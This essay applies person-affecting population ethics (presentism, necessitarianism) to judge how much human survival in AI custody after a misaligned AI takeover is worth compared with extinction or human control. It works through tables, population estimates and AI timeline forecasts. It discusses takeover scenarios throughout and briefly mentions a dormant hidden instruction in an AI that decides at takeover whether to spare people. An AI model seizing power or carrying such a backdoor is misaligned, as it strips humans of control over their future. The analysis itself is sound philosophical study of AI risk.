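# How much survival under AI custody is worth if only existing or certain-to-exist people count

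## The three outcomes and the two ways of counting people

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power over the world from humans. Most of the concern is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers did not intend. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "takeover" only for cases in which misaligned systems end up with effectively all power. It excludes power that AIs acquire by paying people for it, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deal.

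An AI that took over might kill everybody, or it might keep people alive and run the world without them. How much better the second outcome is depends partly on facts about AI and partly on whose lives count. That second question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them. Someone who cares about everyone who might ever live may think that most of humanity's long future is lost either way. Someone who counts only the people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone does, would consider the remaining lifetimes of roughly eight billion people, which is a smaller and more tractable quantity.

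### Extinction, custody and human control

Extinction is the outcome in which the takeover kills every human. Unless qualified, the word means extinction within days or weeks. Redwood Research uses a broader definition, which counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. Under that definition, the last humans could die two centuries after the takeover, long after everyone alive when it happened had died of old age. Someone who cared only about people alive today might then have lost very little.

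Custody is the outcome in which AI holds effectively all power and keeps humans alive without letting them decide their collective future. For example, Mara is a teacher who is 33 when the takeover comes. Ten years later, machines bring her food, a clinic cures her when she falls ill, and her flat is warm. She has friends and work, and she votes for the council that looks after the local parks. But she has no say in how much of the planet the AI uses for its own industry, whether people may leave the Earth, or whether anyone may build a rival AI. Strikes and elections cannot change this, because the AI needs nothing that people could withhold.

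*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats something like Mara's life as a likely result of the present course of AI development. It argues that a mature superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) has no use for human labour, so it has no reason to treat people as farmers treat hens, which suffer as a by-product of egg production. Faint goodwill would then be enough for the AI to look after people, much as most people would save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so took almost no effort.

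Custody could be less comfortable. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give stranger examples, which they don't offer as forecasts. In one, the AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In another, it scans everyone's brain into a simulation, and the first people to master the simulation rule it until the stars die.

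Milder cases are borderline. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which humans resemble Native Americans in the modern United States, poor and with little power, but living under the same laws as everyone else and with some self-determination. Whether this is custody depends on how much humans can decide for themselves. If they run their own schools but others decide the planet's future, they are in custody as defined above.

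Human control is the outcome in which humans keep the power to decide their collective future. They can keep that power without understanding everything done on their behalf. In the happiest of the Astral Codex Ten scenarios, a human government asks superintelligent AIs for things and gets them, without its leaders knowing how. A world in which humans never build superintelligence also counts as human control. Life in these two worlds would be very different, so the comparison with custody depends on which one is meant.

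*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a distinction similar to that between custody and extinction. It defines human extinction separately from permanent human disempowerment, which is compatible with survival and even material prosperity. Disempowerment in this sense is broader than custody, since it can also come about gradually, as people delegate more and more until they have no realistic way to take authority back. The paper also lists irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild. Such a collapse is neither custody nor extinction if it leaves no AI in charge.

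Writers on AI risk disagree so widely about whether a takeover would kill everyone that neither outcome can be dismissed. Redwood Research finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly do so, mainly because keeping people alive would take so little of a powerful AI's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would have to care about people in just the right way, and they think even a "terrarium" of happy humans is a narrow and unlikely result. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI far more powerful than humans would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

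### Whose welfare counts

Welfare means how good or bad things are for a particular person. On a person-affecting view, the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on whether that person exists now, actually, or regardless of the choice. Such views are usually introduced with a 1973 remark by the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Narveson later traced the thought to a 1967 paper, whose main point was that utilitarianism itself asks only that we make people happy. Broome (2005) explains the thought's appeal by saying that to care about people is to care about the people there are and want their lives to go better, which gives no one a reason to want more people. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. On this intuition, a new child may be good or bad for her parents and neighbours, but the goodness of her own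 life is not weighed.

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* classifies these views by whom they treat as *extra*, meaning someone whose welfare does not matter in the same way as other people's. Presentism counts only people who exist at the time of the choice, so all future people are extra. Necessitarianism counts only necessary people, those who exist at some time under every available option. Suppose a parliament is choosing between two pension laws, and the same girl will be born in twenty years under either. Necessitarians count her, but presentists do not.

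Two other positions are easy to confuse with these. Actualism counts everyone who does or ever will exist in the actual world, so whether a possible child counts depends on what people actually do. Total utilitarianism, which is not a person-affecting view, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. A new happy life adds as much to that sum as the same amount of welfare given to someone already alive.

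Thornley's classification has two further families. Comparativism compares outcomes in pairs and treats anyone who exists in only one of the two as extra. On harm-minimisation views, people should do the least harm. Harm here is the gap between a person's welfare and the most that person could have had, and nobody can be harmed in an outcome in which they do not exist.

A person-affecting view still treats extinction as a very large but finite number of early deaths. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* compares saving 100 million people from malaria with averting a risk that would kill everyone alive, then about 7 billion people. If the risk is 10 percent, averting it saves 700 million existing people on average, so a person-affecting view agrees with total utilitarianism that it comes first. If the risk is 1 percent, the figure drops to 70 million, and the person-affecting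 view puts malaria first. Total utilitarianism would still avert the extinction risk, because it also counts the generations who would never be born.

Person-affecting views also differ over whether to count extra people whose lives are bad. Symmetric views ignore all extra people, while asymmetric views ignore only those whose lives are good. Thornley motivates asymmetric views with the case of Nikita, who makes people who count slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives. Symmetric views imply that she acts wrongly, which seems absurd to many people.

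The table applies both ways of counting people to extinction and custody, in a world of three people. Welfare is counted from the takeover onward, and one unit is the welfare of a typical year of life today. Mara is alive at the takeover. Ben and Cho are born later, and only under custody. Thornley's symbol Ω means that a person never exists in that outcome.

| | Extinction | Custody |
|---|---|---|
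| Mara (alive at the takeover) | 0 | 30 |
| Ben (born later, good life) | Ω | 60 |
| Cho (born later, bad life) | Ω | −20 |
| **Sum on a symmetric view** | 0 | 30 |
| **Sum on an asymmetric view** | 0 | 10 |
| **Sum on total utilitarianism** | 0 | 70 |

Presentism and necessitarianism give the same result for this table, since Mara is both the only person alive at the takeover and the only one who exists in both columns. Her 0 under extinction is a loss, because she exists and would otherwise have had 30, but Ben's Ω is not a loss to anybody. In the asymmetric row, a second life like Cho's would reverse the ranking by lowering the sum for custody to −10, below extinction, and no number of lives like Ben's would raise it.

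That last feature belongs to what Thornley calls very hard views, which never allow good extra lives to make up for bad extra lives or for harm to people who count. Hard views let good extra lives make up for bad extra lives, but not for harm to people who count. Soft views let good extra lives make up for both if they are good enough, though even soft views never require anyone to create a good life for its own sake. So only soft views could in principle let an AI's custodians use a flourishing later population to excuse treating Mara badly.

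Thornley also distinguishes between narrow and wide views, which differ over people who would take each other's place. Suppose a couple can have either a healthy child with welfare 100 or a different, unhealthy child with welfare 1. Narrow views permit either choice, since the two children are different people and both are extra. Wide views pair the children as counterparts and require the couple to have the healthy one. The distinction does not apply to presentism. It also makes little difference to a choice between custody and extinction, because extinction leaves no later-born people to pair with the ones born in custody.

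### The basic sum

Mara's 30 units are calculated from two measures, life-years and quality weights. A life-year is one year lived by one person, and a quality weight measures how good that year is. The weight is 1 for a typical year today, 0 for a year neither worth having nor worth avoiding, and negative for anything worse. Health economists use a similar measure, the quality-adjusted life-year, but usually set 1 at full health. A typical present year is more convenient for comparing custody with life as people know it. The choice of zero also matters. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that total welfare is well defined only once a zero point is fixed, which writers generally take to be the threshold at which life becomes worth living.

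The value of custody above extinction is then a sum over the people who count:

**V = Σ s × T × q**

For each person, *s* is the chance of surviving the takeover if the outcome is custody, *T* is the number of years that person would live afterwards, and *q* is the average quality weight of those years. Quick extinction contributes zero, so nothing needs subtracting, but a slow extinction would have some value, which would have to be subtracted from the total. On an asymmetric view, the bad lives of extra people add a negative term.

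The sum is based on a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. Bostrom multiplies the chance of surviving the launch by the years gained and by a quality weight, then compares the product with life expectancy without superintelligence. That simple model has only two outcomes, success and immediate universal death. The sum includes custody as a third outcome with its own value.

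Mara, at 33, has about 40 years left. Bostrom uses the same round figure as a world average, based on a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and a median age a little over 30. If, for illustration, she has an 80 percent chance of living through the takeover and a year in custody is nine-tenths as good as a typical year now (a quality weight, *q*, of 0.9), then custody is worth 0.8 × 40 × 0.9 = 28.8 typical years to her, compared with extinction. If *q* were −0.25 instead, custody would be worth −8 typical years, and she would be better off dead. The survival chance and the years left change the size of the result, but only *q* can change its sign.

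The custody ratio is the value of custody above extinction divided by the value of human control above extinction. If Mara would live the same 40 years under human control at a quality weight of 1, with no takeover to survive, the ratio is 28.8 / 40, or 0.72. If medicine under human control let her live 80 more years instead of 40, the ratio would drop to 0.36, although nothing about custody had changed. The ratio can also exceed 1. If the AI's own medicine kept her alive for another 100 years, and humans in control made no such advance, custody would be worth 72 typical years to her and human control 40, a ratio of 1.8.

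The arithmetic relies on two assumptions. The first is that we can multiply average length by average quality instead of valuing each possible outcome separately. Suppose custody would give Mara, with equal probability, either 10 years of quality 0 or 70 years of quality 1. Her average is 40 years at an average quality of 0.5, which suggests a value of 20. The right answer is 35, because the long life is also the good one. When length and quality are correlated like this, we have to multiply before averaging. The second assumption is that years add up, both across people and within a life, so that an even chance of 40 years is worth exactly 20 certain ones. Greaves adds across people for simplicity and notes that one could instead give extra weight to the worse off. Bostrom relaxes the assumption within a life, in a version of the model where each further year is worth somewhat less than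 the one before.

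## Whom each view counts when extinction is one of the options

In the three-person table, presentism and necessitarianism both counted only Mara. The two views count the same living people whenever quick extinction now is one of the options, and the proof is short.

### A takeover happening now

Suppose a takeover is under way and the only options left are extinction and custody. Let *P* be the people who have already died, *A* the people alive at that moment, and *F* the people whom parents would conceive later if the AI kept humanity alive. The people in *P* and *A* exist at some time under either option, but those in *F* exist only under custody.

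A necessary person must exist at some time under both options. The dead (*P*) and the living (*A*) meet this condition, but no one in *F* does, because no one is conceived after quick extinction. Necessitarianism therefore counts *P* and *A*, while presentism counts only *A*.

The views can therefore disagree only about the dead, and the dead matter to the comparison only if custody can be better or worse for them than extinction. Some philosophers think it can. For example, a composer's life may have gone better if people still play her music. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, expects the effect of present actions on past people to be small or zero, depending on what well-being is. A necessitarian would have to count even a small effect, since the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. This report treats the effect as zero from here on, so the dead add the same amount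 to both options and cancel out.

Everyone in *F* is extra on both views. If custody lasted ten thousand years and a trillion people lived good lives in it, neither sum would include any of those lives. Mara's daughter, born a year after the takeover, would affect the sums only through the difference she made to Mara and others already alive. The asymmetric versions of the views, which count bad extra lives, also agree, because both views treat the same people as extra.

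Pregnancy complicates the line between *A* and *F*. Bostrom makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which he says are not yet persons but may become persons whose lives present actions influence. Our World in Data gives 132 million births for 2025, which implies that about 100 million pregnancies at any moment are on course to end in a birth. Both views count these children if a person begins to exist at conception, but neither counts nearly all of them if a person begins to exist at birth, because quick extinction would come before they were born. The exceptions are the two or three million babies born in each week that the killing takes, who would exist under both options but do not exist at the time of the choice.

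A slow extinction would barely change the result. People might go on having children for a century or two before the last of them died, so some later-born people would exist under extinction too. But a child is necessary only if the same child would also be born under AI custody, and couples would almost never conceive with the same sperm and egg in both outcomes.

### A takeover ten years away

Most choices about AI come well before any takeover. Suppose a parliament picks one of two safety rules for AI developers in December 2026, and an AI takes over in December 2036 under either rule. Under the first, the AI would kill everyone, and under the second, it would keep everyone in custody. Children born in the ten years before the takeover would exist even under the rule that leads to extinction, so the proof no longer automatically excludes them.

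Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the children born before the takeover under the two rules. The necessary people are *P*, *A* and whoever belongs to both *B*₁ and *B*₂. Presentism still counts only *A*, so the two views differ over the children who belong to both sets.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), puts the world's population at 8.30 billion in July 2026. Our World in Data reports 63 million deaths for 2025. If deaths stayed at that level and births at 132 million a year, ten years would bring 630 million deaths and 1.32 billion births, leaving about 8.99 billion people alive at the takeover. This fits the UN projection of just over 9 billion by 2037.

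Presentism counts everyone alive in 2026, but about 630 million of them will die before the takeover. (The true number is slightly lower, because that figure includes some children born after the vote.) That leaves about 7.7 billion people who count and would face the takeover, or 85 percent of everyone who would face it. The other 15 percent, whom presentism leaves out, are 1.3 billion children under ten, who have the most years to lose.

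The number of these children that necessitarianism adds depends on how fast the parliament's choice changes who is born. A man produces millions of sperm at a time, each with different genes, and a delay of seconds can change which one reaches the egg. The two rules lead to different headlines, hirings and share prices. If a couple goes to bed ten minutes later because one of them stayed up to read the news, they can conceive a different child, who will in turn affect when other people conceive. Bostrom relies on the same mechanism in a footnote. He writes that rival actions with any significant effect on the future are very likely to lead to separate sets of people, so there are typically no future people whose welfare present actions affect.

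Nobody has measured how fast this happens, but a simple model shows what depends on it. Suppose the share of conceptions that are the same under both rules halves every *h* years. Conceptions in the first 9.25 years lead to births before the takeover, so the number of children conceived after the vote who exist under both rules is

**132 million × (*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−9.25/*h*))**

The roughly 100 million already in the womb come on top. The table adds both groups to the 7.7 billion and ignores child deaths.

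| Who counts in December 2026 | Still alive at the takeover | Share of everyone then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 7.7 billion | 85% |
| Necessitarianism, *h* = 1 month | 7.8 billion | 87% |
| Necessitarianism, *h* = 1 year | 8.0 billion | 89% |
| Necessitarianism, *h* = 5 years | 8.5 billion | 94% |
| Necessitarianism, no births affected | 9.0 billion | 100% |

When a public decision concerns the world's most closely watched industry, the time before it changes who is conceived seems closer to a month than to five years. News reaches billions of people within a day, and weather is chaotic, so even people who never hear of the vote will soon have slightly different days and conceive different children. If a month is about right, the two views differ by only about 2 percent of the people at stake, and most of that difference is pregnancies already under way.

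The bottom row describes a rarer sort of choice. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer still harms people on a necessitarian view. It concludes that for an extinction a hundred years away, the view would count everyone alive then who dies. This is correct if nobody knows about the bomb and it affects nothing until it goes off. The nearest equivalent for AI is a hidden instruction that lies dormant in a system until the takeover and then determines whether the system spares people. An ordinary policy affects a great deal before then, including who is born, so most of the victims under one policy would never have been born under the other.

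Bostrom's paper does not consistently separate these two cases. He calculates the person-affecting loss from sudden extinction using the six billion people alive when he wrote, but a footnote allows readers to use the population at the time of doomsday instead. That works for a decision made just before doomsday, but for one made decades earlier it is hard to reconcile with his later footnote, where he says that few of the people born in between would be the same people whatever anyone did.

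Wide necessitarianism avoids most of this, since the usual versions that Thornley describes match as many people as possible in one outcome with counterparts in the other. A girl born in Lagos in 2031 under one rule would have a counterpart under the other, and both would count. If both rules led to the same number of births, a wide view would count all 1.3 billion children, even if no child born under one rule would have been born under the other. So a necessitarian who finds it absurd to ignore these children can count them by dropping the requirement that the same child be born under each rule.

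### Who counts changes with the date of the choice

Suppose Lena is born in 2030 and is six at the takeover. In December 2026, presentism gives her welfare no weight, and narrow necessitarianism almost certainly gives it none either. Ten years later, if someone can still choose between extinction and custody, both views count her fully, even if her prospects have not changed.

Because the people a presentist counts depend on the date, a presentist can value the same safety project differently in different years. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives the example of spending a billion dollars to reduce extinction risk. To someone who counts only people alive now, spending it in ten years is worth less than spending it today, because some of those people will have died by then and their replacements matter little. After waiting the ten years, a presentist would count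 the replacements and see no such loss.

Such changes can leave even the people who count all along worse off. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, shows this for actualism with a pair of choices. The first decides whether Bob will exist. Without him, Alice has a welfare of 3. If he exists, a second choice gives either 2 to Alice and 5 to Bob, or 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The chooser knows that Bob would count by then, and that they would therefore pick the first division, which has the larger total. At the first choice only Alice counts, and 3 is better for her than 2, so the chooser prevents Bob's existence. Alice ends up with 3, although she would have had 4 if the chooser had let Bob exist and then picked the second division.

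Gustafsson argues against the view that only actual people matter, but the same numbers can be used against presentism and necessitarianism, provided Bob is alive by the second choice. He does not exist at the first choice and might never exist, but by the second he exists whatever happens. A government could face a similar problem if it expected its successor to bargain with an AI on behalf of everyone alive in 2036, and if its policies today affected how many children would share in the bargain.

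### How much this matters on current forecasts

Presentism leaves out more people the longer the wait between choice and takeover. Forecasts of AI progress are therefore relevant, but they mostly predict what AI will be able to do, and a capable AI might not take over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several dates: when AI reaches some level of ability, when human decisions can no longer change what happens, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead.

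Some forecasts now give very short timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control of its future that year, but considers it a realistic possibility.

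Others disagree. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the recent evidence is about automating AI research and does not show that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, where a shortage of data might hold them back. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that an expert panel gave a much later median forecast, 2050, for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defines partly by whether AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

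If the takeover came a year after the choice, the children born in between would number about 130 million, or 1.6 percent of everyone alive. Leaving them out would be a small error compared with the uncertainty about whether people would survive the takeover. After ten years the figure is the 15 percent above. For a takeover in 2050, it would be about a third, assuming births stay near their present level and the population follows the UN's path towards 10 billion in 2058. On the shortest forecasts, then, someone choosing today can treat presentism and necessitarianism as one view and count only the living, but someone who expects AI to take decades has to decide whether to count these children too.

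The UN's projections may be too high. The Chinese report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026) describes an August paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Fewer births would narrow the gap between the views. With 110 million births a year instead of 132 million, for instance, presentism would leave out 1.1 billion children over ten years instead of 1.32 billion.

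The relevant wait also lasts until the killing itself, which could come years after humans can no longer influence the outcome. Suppose people can influence an AI's goals until 2028, and the AI decides in 2034 whether to keep them. The last useful choice is then in 2028, and even at that date presentism doesn't count the people who will be born over the next six years.

### Human control as a third option

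Necessary people are those who exist under every option, so adding an option can remove people from this group but never add anyone. When quick extinction is an option, only the dead and the living are necessary. Adding human control as an option removes none of them, because they have already come into existence. With all three outcomes available, both views therefore still count exactly the people alive at the time of the choice.

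This is convenient for the custody ratio because both of its terms are sums over the same people. If human control led to a civilisation of trillions across the galaxy, and custody to a few million people in a reserve, the difference would affect the ratio only through its effects on people alive now.

More strangely, removing extinction from the options can change who is certain to exist. Suppose a clinic has stored one egg and one sperm and will combine them next month under either AI custody or human control. The child, Dev, would exist in both outcomes but not under extinction, so Dev is certain to exist only if extinction is not an option.

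| | Extinction | Custody | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Dev | Ω | 70 | 50 |

While extinction is an option, Dev is extra because Dev would not exist in every outcome. Necessitarianism therefore compares only Mara's 40 under human control with her 30 under custody, and ranks human control first. If someone rules out extinction, Dev becomes necessary, and custody ranks first with a total of 100 to human control's 90. Removing extinction reverses the ranking of the other two options even though nobody wanted extinction. Presentism counts only Mara, so it ranks human control first both times. The reversal requires someone like Dev, who would exist under both custody and human control. Those futures differ so much that few people conceived more than a short time after the choice would exist in both.

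In practice, people choose between policies that make each outcome more or less likely. Thornley notes that it remains an open question how to extend person-affecting views to risky choices. One way is to count only people who are certain to exist under every policy. If each policy carries some chance of immediate extinction, only people who already exist count. Another way is to compare the policies circumstance by circumstance. A later-born child could then count in circumstances where both policies lead to survival, but only if she were conceived in the same way under both, so few such children would count.

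### Could the necessary population be vast?

On standard physics, no effect of a choice made on Earth travels faster than light, so an alien born next year on a planet a thousand light years away will exist whatever we decide. If such aliens count as persons, this one is a necessary person, even though presentism ignores anyone born after the choice. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and the farthest galaxies that anything from Earth could reach are billions of light years away. The region our influence has touched grows in every direction, and after billions of years, hundreds of billions of stars might lie within a century of its edge. If even a small fraction of those stars had inhabitants, the necessary people could outnumber the eight billion on Earth many times over.

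But for this to affect anyone's decision, something from Earth has to change those aliens' lives for better or worse, and it has to arrive in time. Even the faintest radiation from Earth might be enough to start altering which aliens are conceived. From then on, the number of necessary people there can only fall, as those already born die. A ship launched today at 99 percent of the speed of light would reach a planet a thousand light years away about ten years after the first light, which is soon enough. At a million light years, it would arrive some ten thousand years after. Any delay before launch adds to the wait. The argument therefore works best if many alien civilisations have lifespans of centuries or much longer, or if Earth sends out signals or ships very soon. It also assumes that such civilisations exist within reach and that physics allows no faster way to influence them. None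 of this is known to be false, and for someone who multiplies probabilities by numbers of people, a small chance of an enormous population could outweigh everyone on Earth.

Even so, distant aliens may make little difference to how custody compares with extinction. The AI could send the same ships to the same stars whether or not it left humans alive at home. The aliens would then add the same amount to both outcomes and cancel out, as the dead do. They would matter to this comparison if an AI that cared enough to keep humans alive was also more likely to treat aliens well, or if looking after humans changed how far it expanded. They could matter much more in a comparison with human control, since humans and a misaligned AI might treat the aliens they met very differently.

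Copying minds could increase the number of lives that presentism and necessitarianism count. An AI might scan Mara's brain and run a thousand copies who each remember being her. If each copy continues the life of Mara, who already exists, and its welfare counts in full, both views count a thousand lives instead of one. With eight billion people to copy, the total could grow as far as the AI's computers allowed. This requires that copying a mind is possible, that the copies are conscious, and that the AI copies existing people instead of designing new minds. Copying would also multiply the harm if custody were bad, and a thousand miserable copies would be as large a loss as a thousand happy ones would be a gain.

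The argument also depends on what happens to a person who divides. If division is a kind of death, Mara ends when the copying begins, and the copies are new people, who are extra on both views. A rival theory, the multiple-occupancy view, holds that someone who will later divide in two was two people all along, sharing one body until the split. Thornley points out that on the orthodox form of this theory, the second person never exists if no division takes place. Nobody copies Mara under quick extinction, so when that is an option, only one Mara is certain to exist and the other 999 are extra. To count them all, a necessitarian would have to hold that they exist even if no one ever copies Mara, or that every copy's welfare belongs to the one original Mara.

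## Where the two counting rules run into trouble

Presentism and necessitarianism count the people a takeover would kill, but not the people who would be born in custody afterwards. Most objections to these views are about the people born later.

### A plan that looks worse once children are born

Suppose an AI takes over in December 2026 and lets a community of 100 people choose between two kinds of custody. In comfortable custody, each year is as good as a typical year today, but the AI will quickly kill everyone in December 2076. In plain custody, each year has a quality weight of 0.8, but the AI never kills anyone. The 100 people are all 33, like Mara, and would die of old age at 73, in 2066. In 2036 they have 100 children, who would also live to 73 if the AI didn't kill them. The table gives the typical years still to come at each date.

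| Date | Who counts on presentism | Comfortable custody | Plain custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 100 adults with 40 years left | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| December 2056 | The same adults with 10 years left, and 100 people aged 20 | 3,000 | 5,040 |

In 2026 a presentist prefers comfortable custody, because everyone who counts will be dead before the killing starts. In 2056 the children exist, so they count too, and comfortable custody would kill them at 40. The presentist now thinks the community chose badly, although nothing unexpected has happened. Narrow necessitarians have the same problem. The two kinds of custody would almost certainly lead to different children, so none of the children count in 2026.

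If the AI allowed one switch, in 2056, the original 100 people would lose 200 typical years in total by switching. A presentist in 2026 would foresee the switch and give up almost 200 years of those people's lives to make it impossible.

One answer is that obligations often begin when someone is born. A mother owes her daughter food and shelter only once the daughter exists. This explains why a verdict might change, but few people would think well of parents who arranged in advance to be unable to feed a child they expected to have. A presentist could avoid such plans by counting everyone they expect to be alive at later decisions, but that means giving up presentism. The problem is milder when the choice is simply between custody and quick extinction, because people born later would be glad of the choice unless their lives were bad.

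### An option nobody wants

Under necessitarianism, Dev, the child from the stored egg and sperm, counted only if someone had ruled out extinction, and counting Dev reversed the ranking of custody and human control. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (Thornley, posting as EJT, 2024) retells an old joke with this pattern. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waiter comes back to say that there is also cherry, Morgenbesser switches to blueberry.

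A necessitarian could respond by switching to comparativism, which compares options two at a time. Dev would then count in any comparison of custody with human control, whether or not extinction was possible. But comparativism has its own problem, which Pummer (2024) illustrates in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* with a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised in the 1980s.

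| | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 50 | Ω |
| Option B | Ω | 100 | 50 |
| Option C | 50 | Ω | 100 |

Only Bobby exists in both A and B, and he does better in B. Only Carley exists in both B and C, and she does better in C. Only Amy exists in both C and A, and she does better in A, so every option loses to another. Necessitarianism avoids this circle only because nobody exists in all three options, and so nobody counts. One way out that Pummer considers is to permit whichever option loses by the least. Here all three lose by 50, so all three would be permissible.

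That seems reasonable to say about Amy, Bobby and Carley. It would be a poor thing to say about eight billion people facing extinction, but it doesn't apply to them because they exist in every outcome.

### Custody without children

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies.

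An AI could offer people in its custody the same bargain, a thousand years of life each if they have no children. For eight billion people, that comes to 8 trillion life-years, compared with 320 billion if they have 40 years each and can have children. Both presentism and necessitarianism would strongly favour the bargain. If childlessness did the living no harm, even one extra day of life per person would be enough for both views to prefer childless custody to custody in which humanity flourished for another million years.

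Parfit traces this verdict to the principle that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. He thinks this principle is deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. Suppose Clare could either conceive a child now who would die of a disease at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now is not worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist. If Clare should wait because conceiving now would have a worse outcome, then an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

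Clare's case does not settle the question about custody, because she has one child either way. A wide necessitarian can pair the two possible children and tell Clare to wait, yet be indifferent to whether anyone has children at all. Parfit goes further by arguing that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On his wide principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Ending history would then be much worse, because a thousand years for each living person is a small benefit next to what later generations would have received.

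EJT sets out an argument by the philosopher Tomi Francis that does not rely on such benefits. It can be framed as a choice between three kinds of custody.

| | 100 people already alive | 10 billion people born later |
|---|---|---|
| A: no children | 40 | Ω |
| B: equal lives | 41 | 41 |
| C: better lives for the later-born | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, since everyone alive gains and the newcomers have good lives. C seems better than B, since 100 people lose a little and 10 billion people gain a lot. So C is better than A, even though they differ only in C's 10 billion extra happy people. A defender can deny that B is better than A when C is also available, because B then leaves the newcomers worse off than they could have been. But it is odd to protect the newcomers from that disadvantage by choosing A, where they never exist and everyone alive is worse off than in B.

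The best reply for person-affecting views is that childless custody would, in most real cases, be bad for the living. Many people want children, and many want humanity to continue after them. If losing both lowered the average quality weight from 1 to 0.9 for 40 years, the loss would be 32 billion typical years. But a thousand-year lifespan would easily make up for that, and in Parfit's story everyone chooses the bargain freely. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that the happiness of possible future people adds to it. A person-affecting theorist can therefore want humanity to continue, but needs a reason other than the good lives future people would have.

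Without such a reason, the verdicts are hard to believe. Thornley reports a referee's example in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person accepts the slight pain of scratching a finger. On hard views the scratch is wrong, and on soft views it is permissible but not required.

### What else a person-affecting view has to deny

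Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, examines the claim that improving future people's lives can never be better than improving present people's lives. Each of his impossibility proofs shows that this claim conflicts with a set of principles that individually look plausible, so anyone who holds it must reject at least one of them. In the smallest version of one proof, 1 stands for a great life and 0 for one that is only okay but still worth living. Mara is alive now, and the others would be born later.

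| | Mara | Ben | Cho | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ω | Ω |
| Great future | 0 | Ω | Ω | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ω | Ω |

The first principle, Anonymity, is that it makes no difference which people have which lives. The great future and the rearranged outcome each contain two great lives and one okay life, so they are equally good. The second, Same-Person Pareto, is that if two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. The rearranged outcome is therefore better than the great present, because Ben gains and nobody loses. By the third principle, transitivity, these two results imply that the great future is better than the great present, even though it is worse for Mara.

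A person-affecting theorist will reject Anonymity, since the point of the view is that it matters whose life it is. Wilkinson anticipates this, and his next proof replaces Anonymity with the much weaker assumption that any two outcomes with the same number of people can be compared.

This proof's conclusion is harder to avoid. Presentism avoids it by rejecting Same-Person Pareto, because it gives no weight to a gain for someone who will be born later whatever happens. Necessitarianism also rejects the principle whenever a third option would leave that person unborn. A necessitarian who compares options only in pairs can keep Same-Person Pareto, but then the ranking of the proof's three outcomes is circular, as it was with Amy, Bobby and Carley, and violates transitivity.

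Further proofs involve risk. Suppose a vastly larger gain can always make up for a slightly lower chance of success. Repeating this trade many times leads from a guaranteed improvement of the far future to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a far greater one. By transitivity, that chance can still be better than a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive. To cover larger future populations, Wilkinson also assumes that adding one extremely happy person cannot turn an improvement into a change for the worse.

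These results are strong evidence against ignoring later people altogether. They don't directly show that childless custody is worse than custody with children, because every future in his proofs contains some later people. Someone could accept that later people's lives matter if those people exist, and still think it is no loss if no later people exist.

### Misery among people born in custody

Person-affecting views often start from two claims: an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for someone, and existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. As EJT points out, together they imply that creating miserable people isn't bad. On a symmetric view, custody where the living thrive and their great-grandchildren suffer from birth to death is therefore no worse than custody where everyone thrives. An asymmetric view avoids this implication, but under it custody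 can rank below extinction even when every living person gains.

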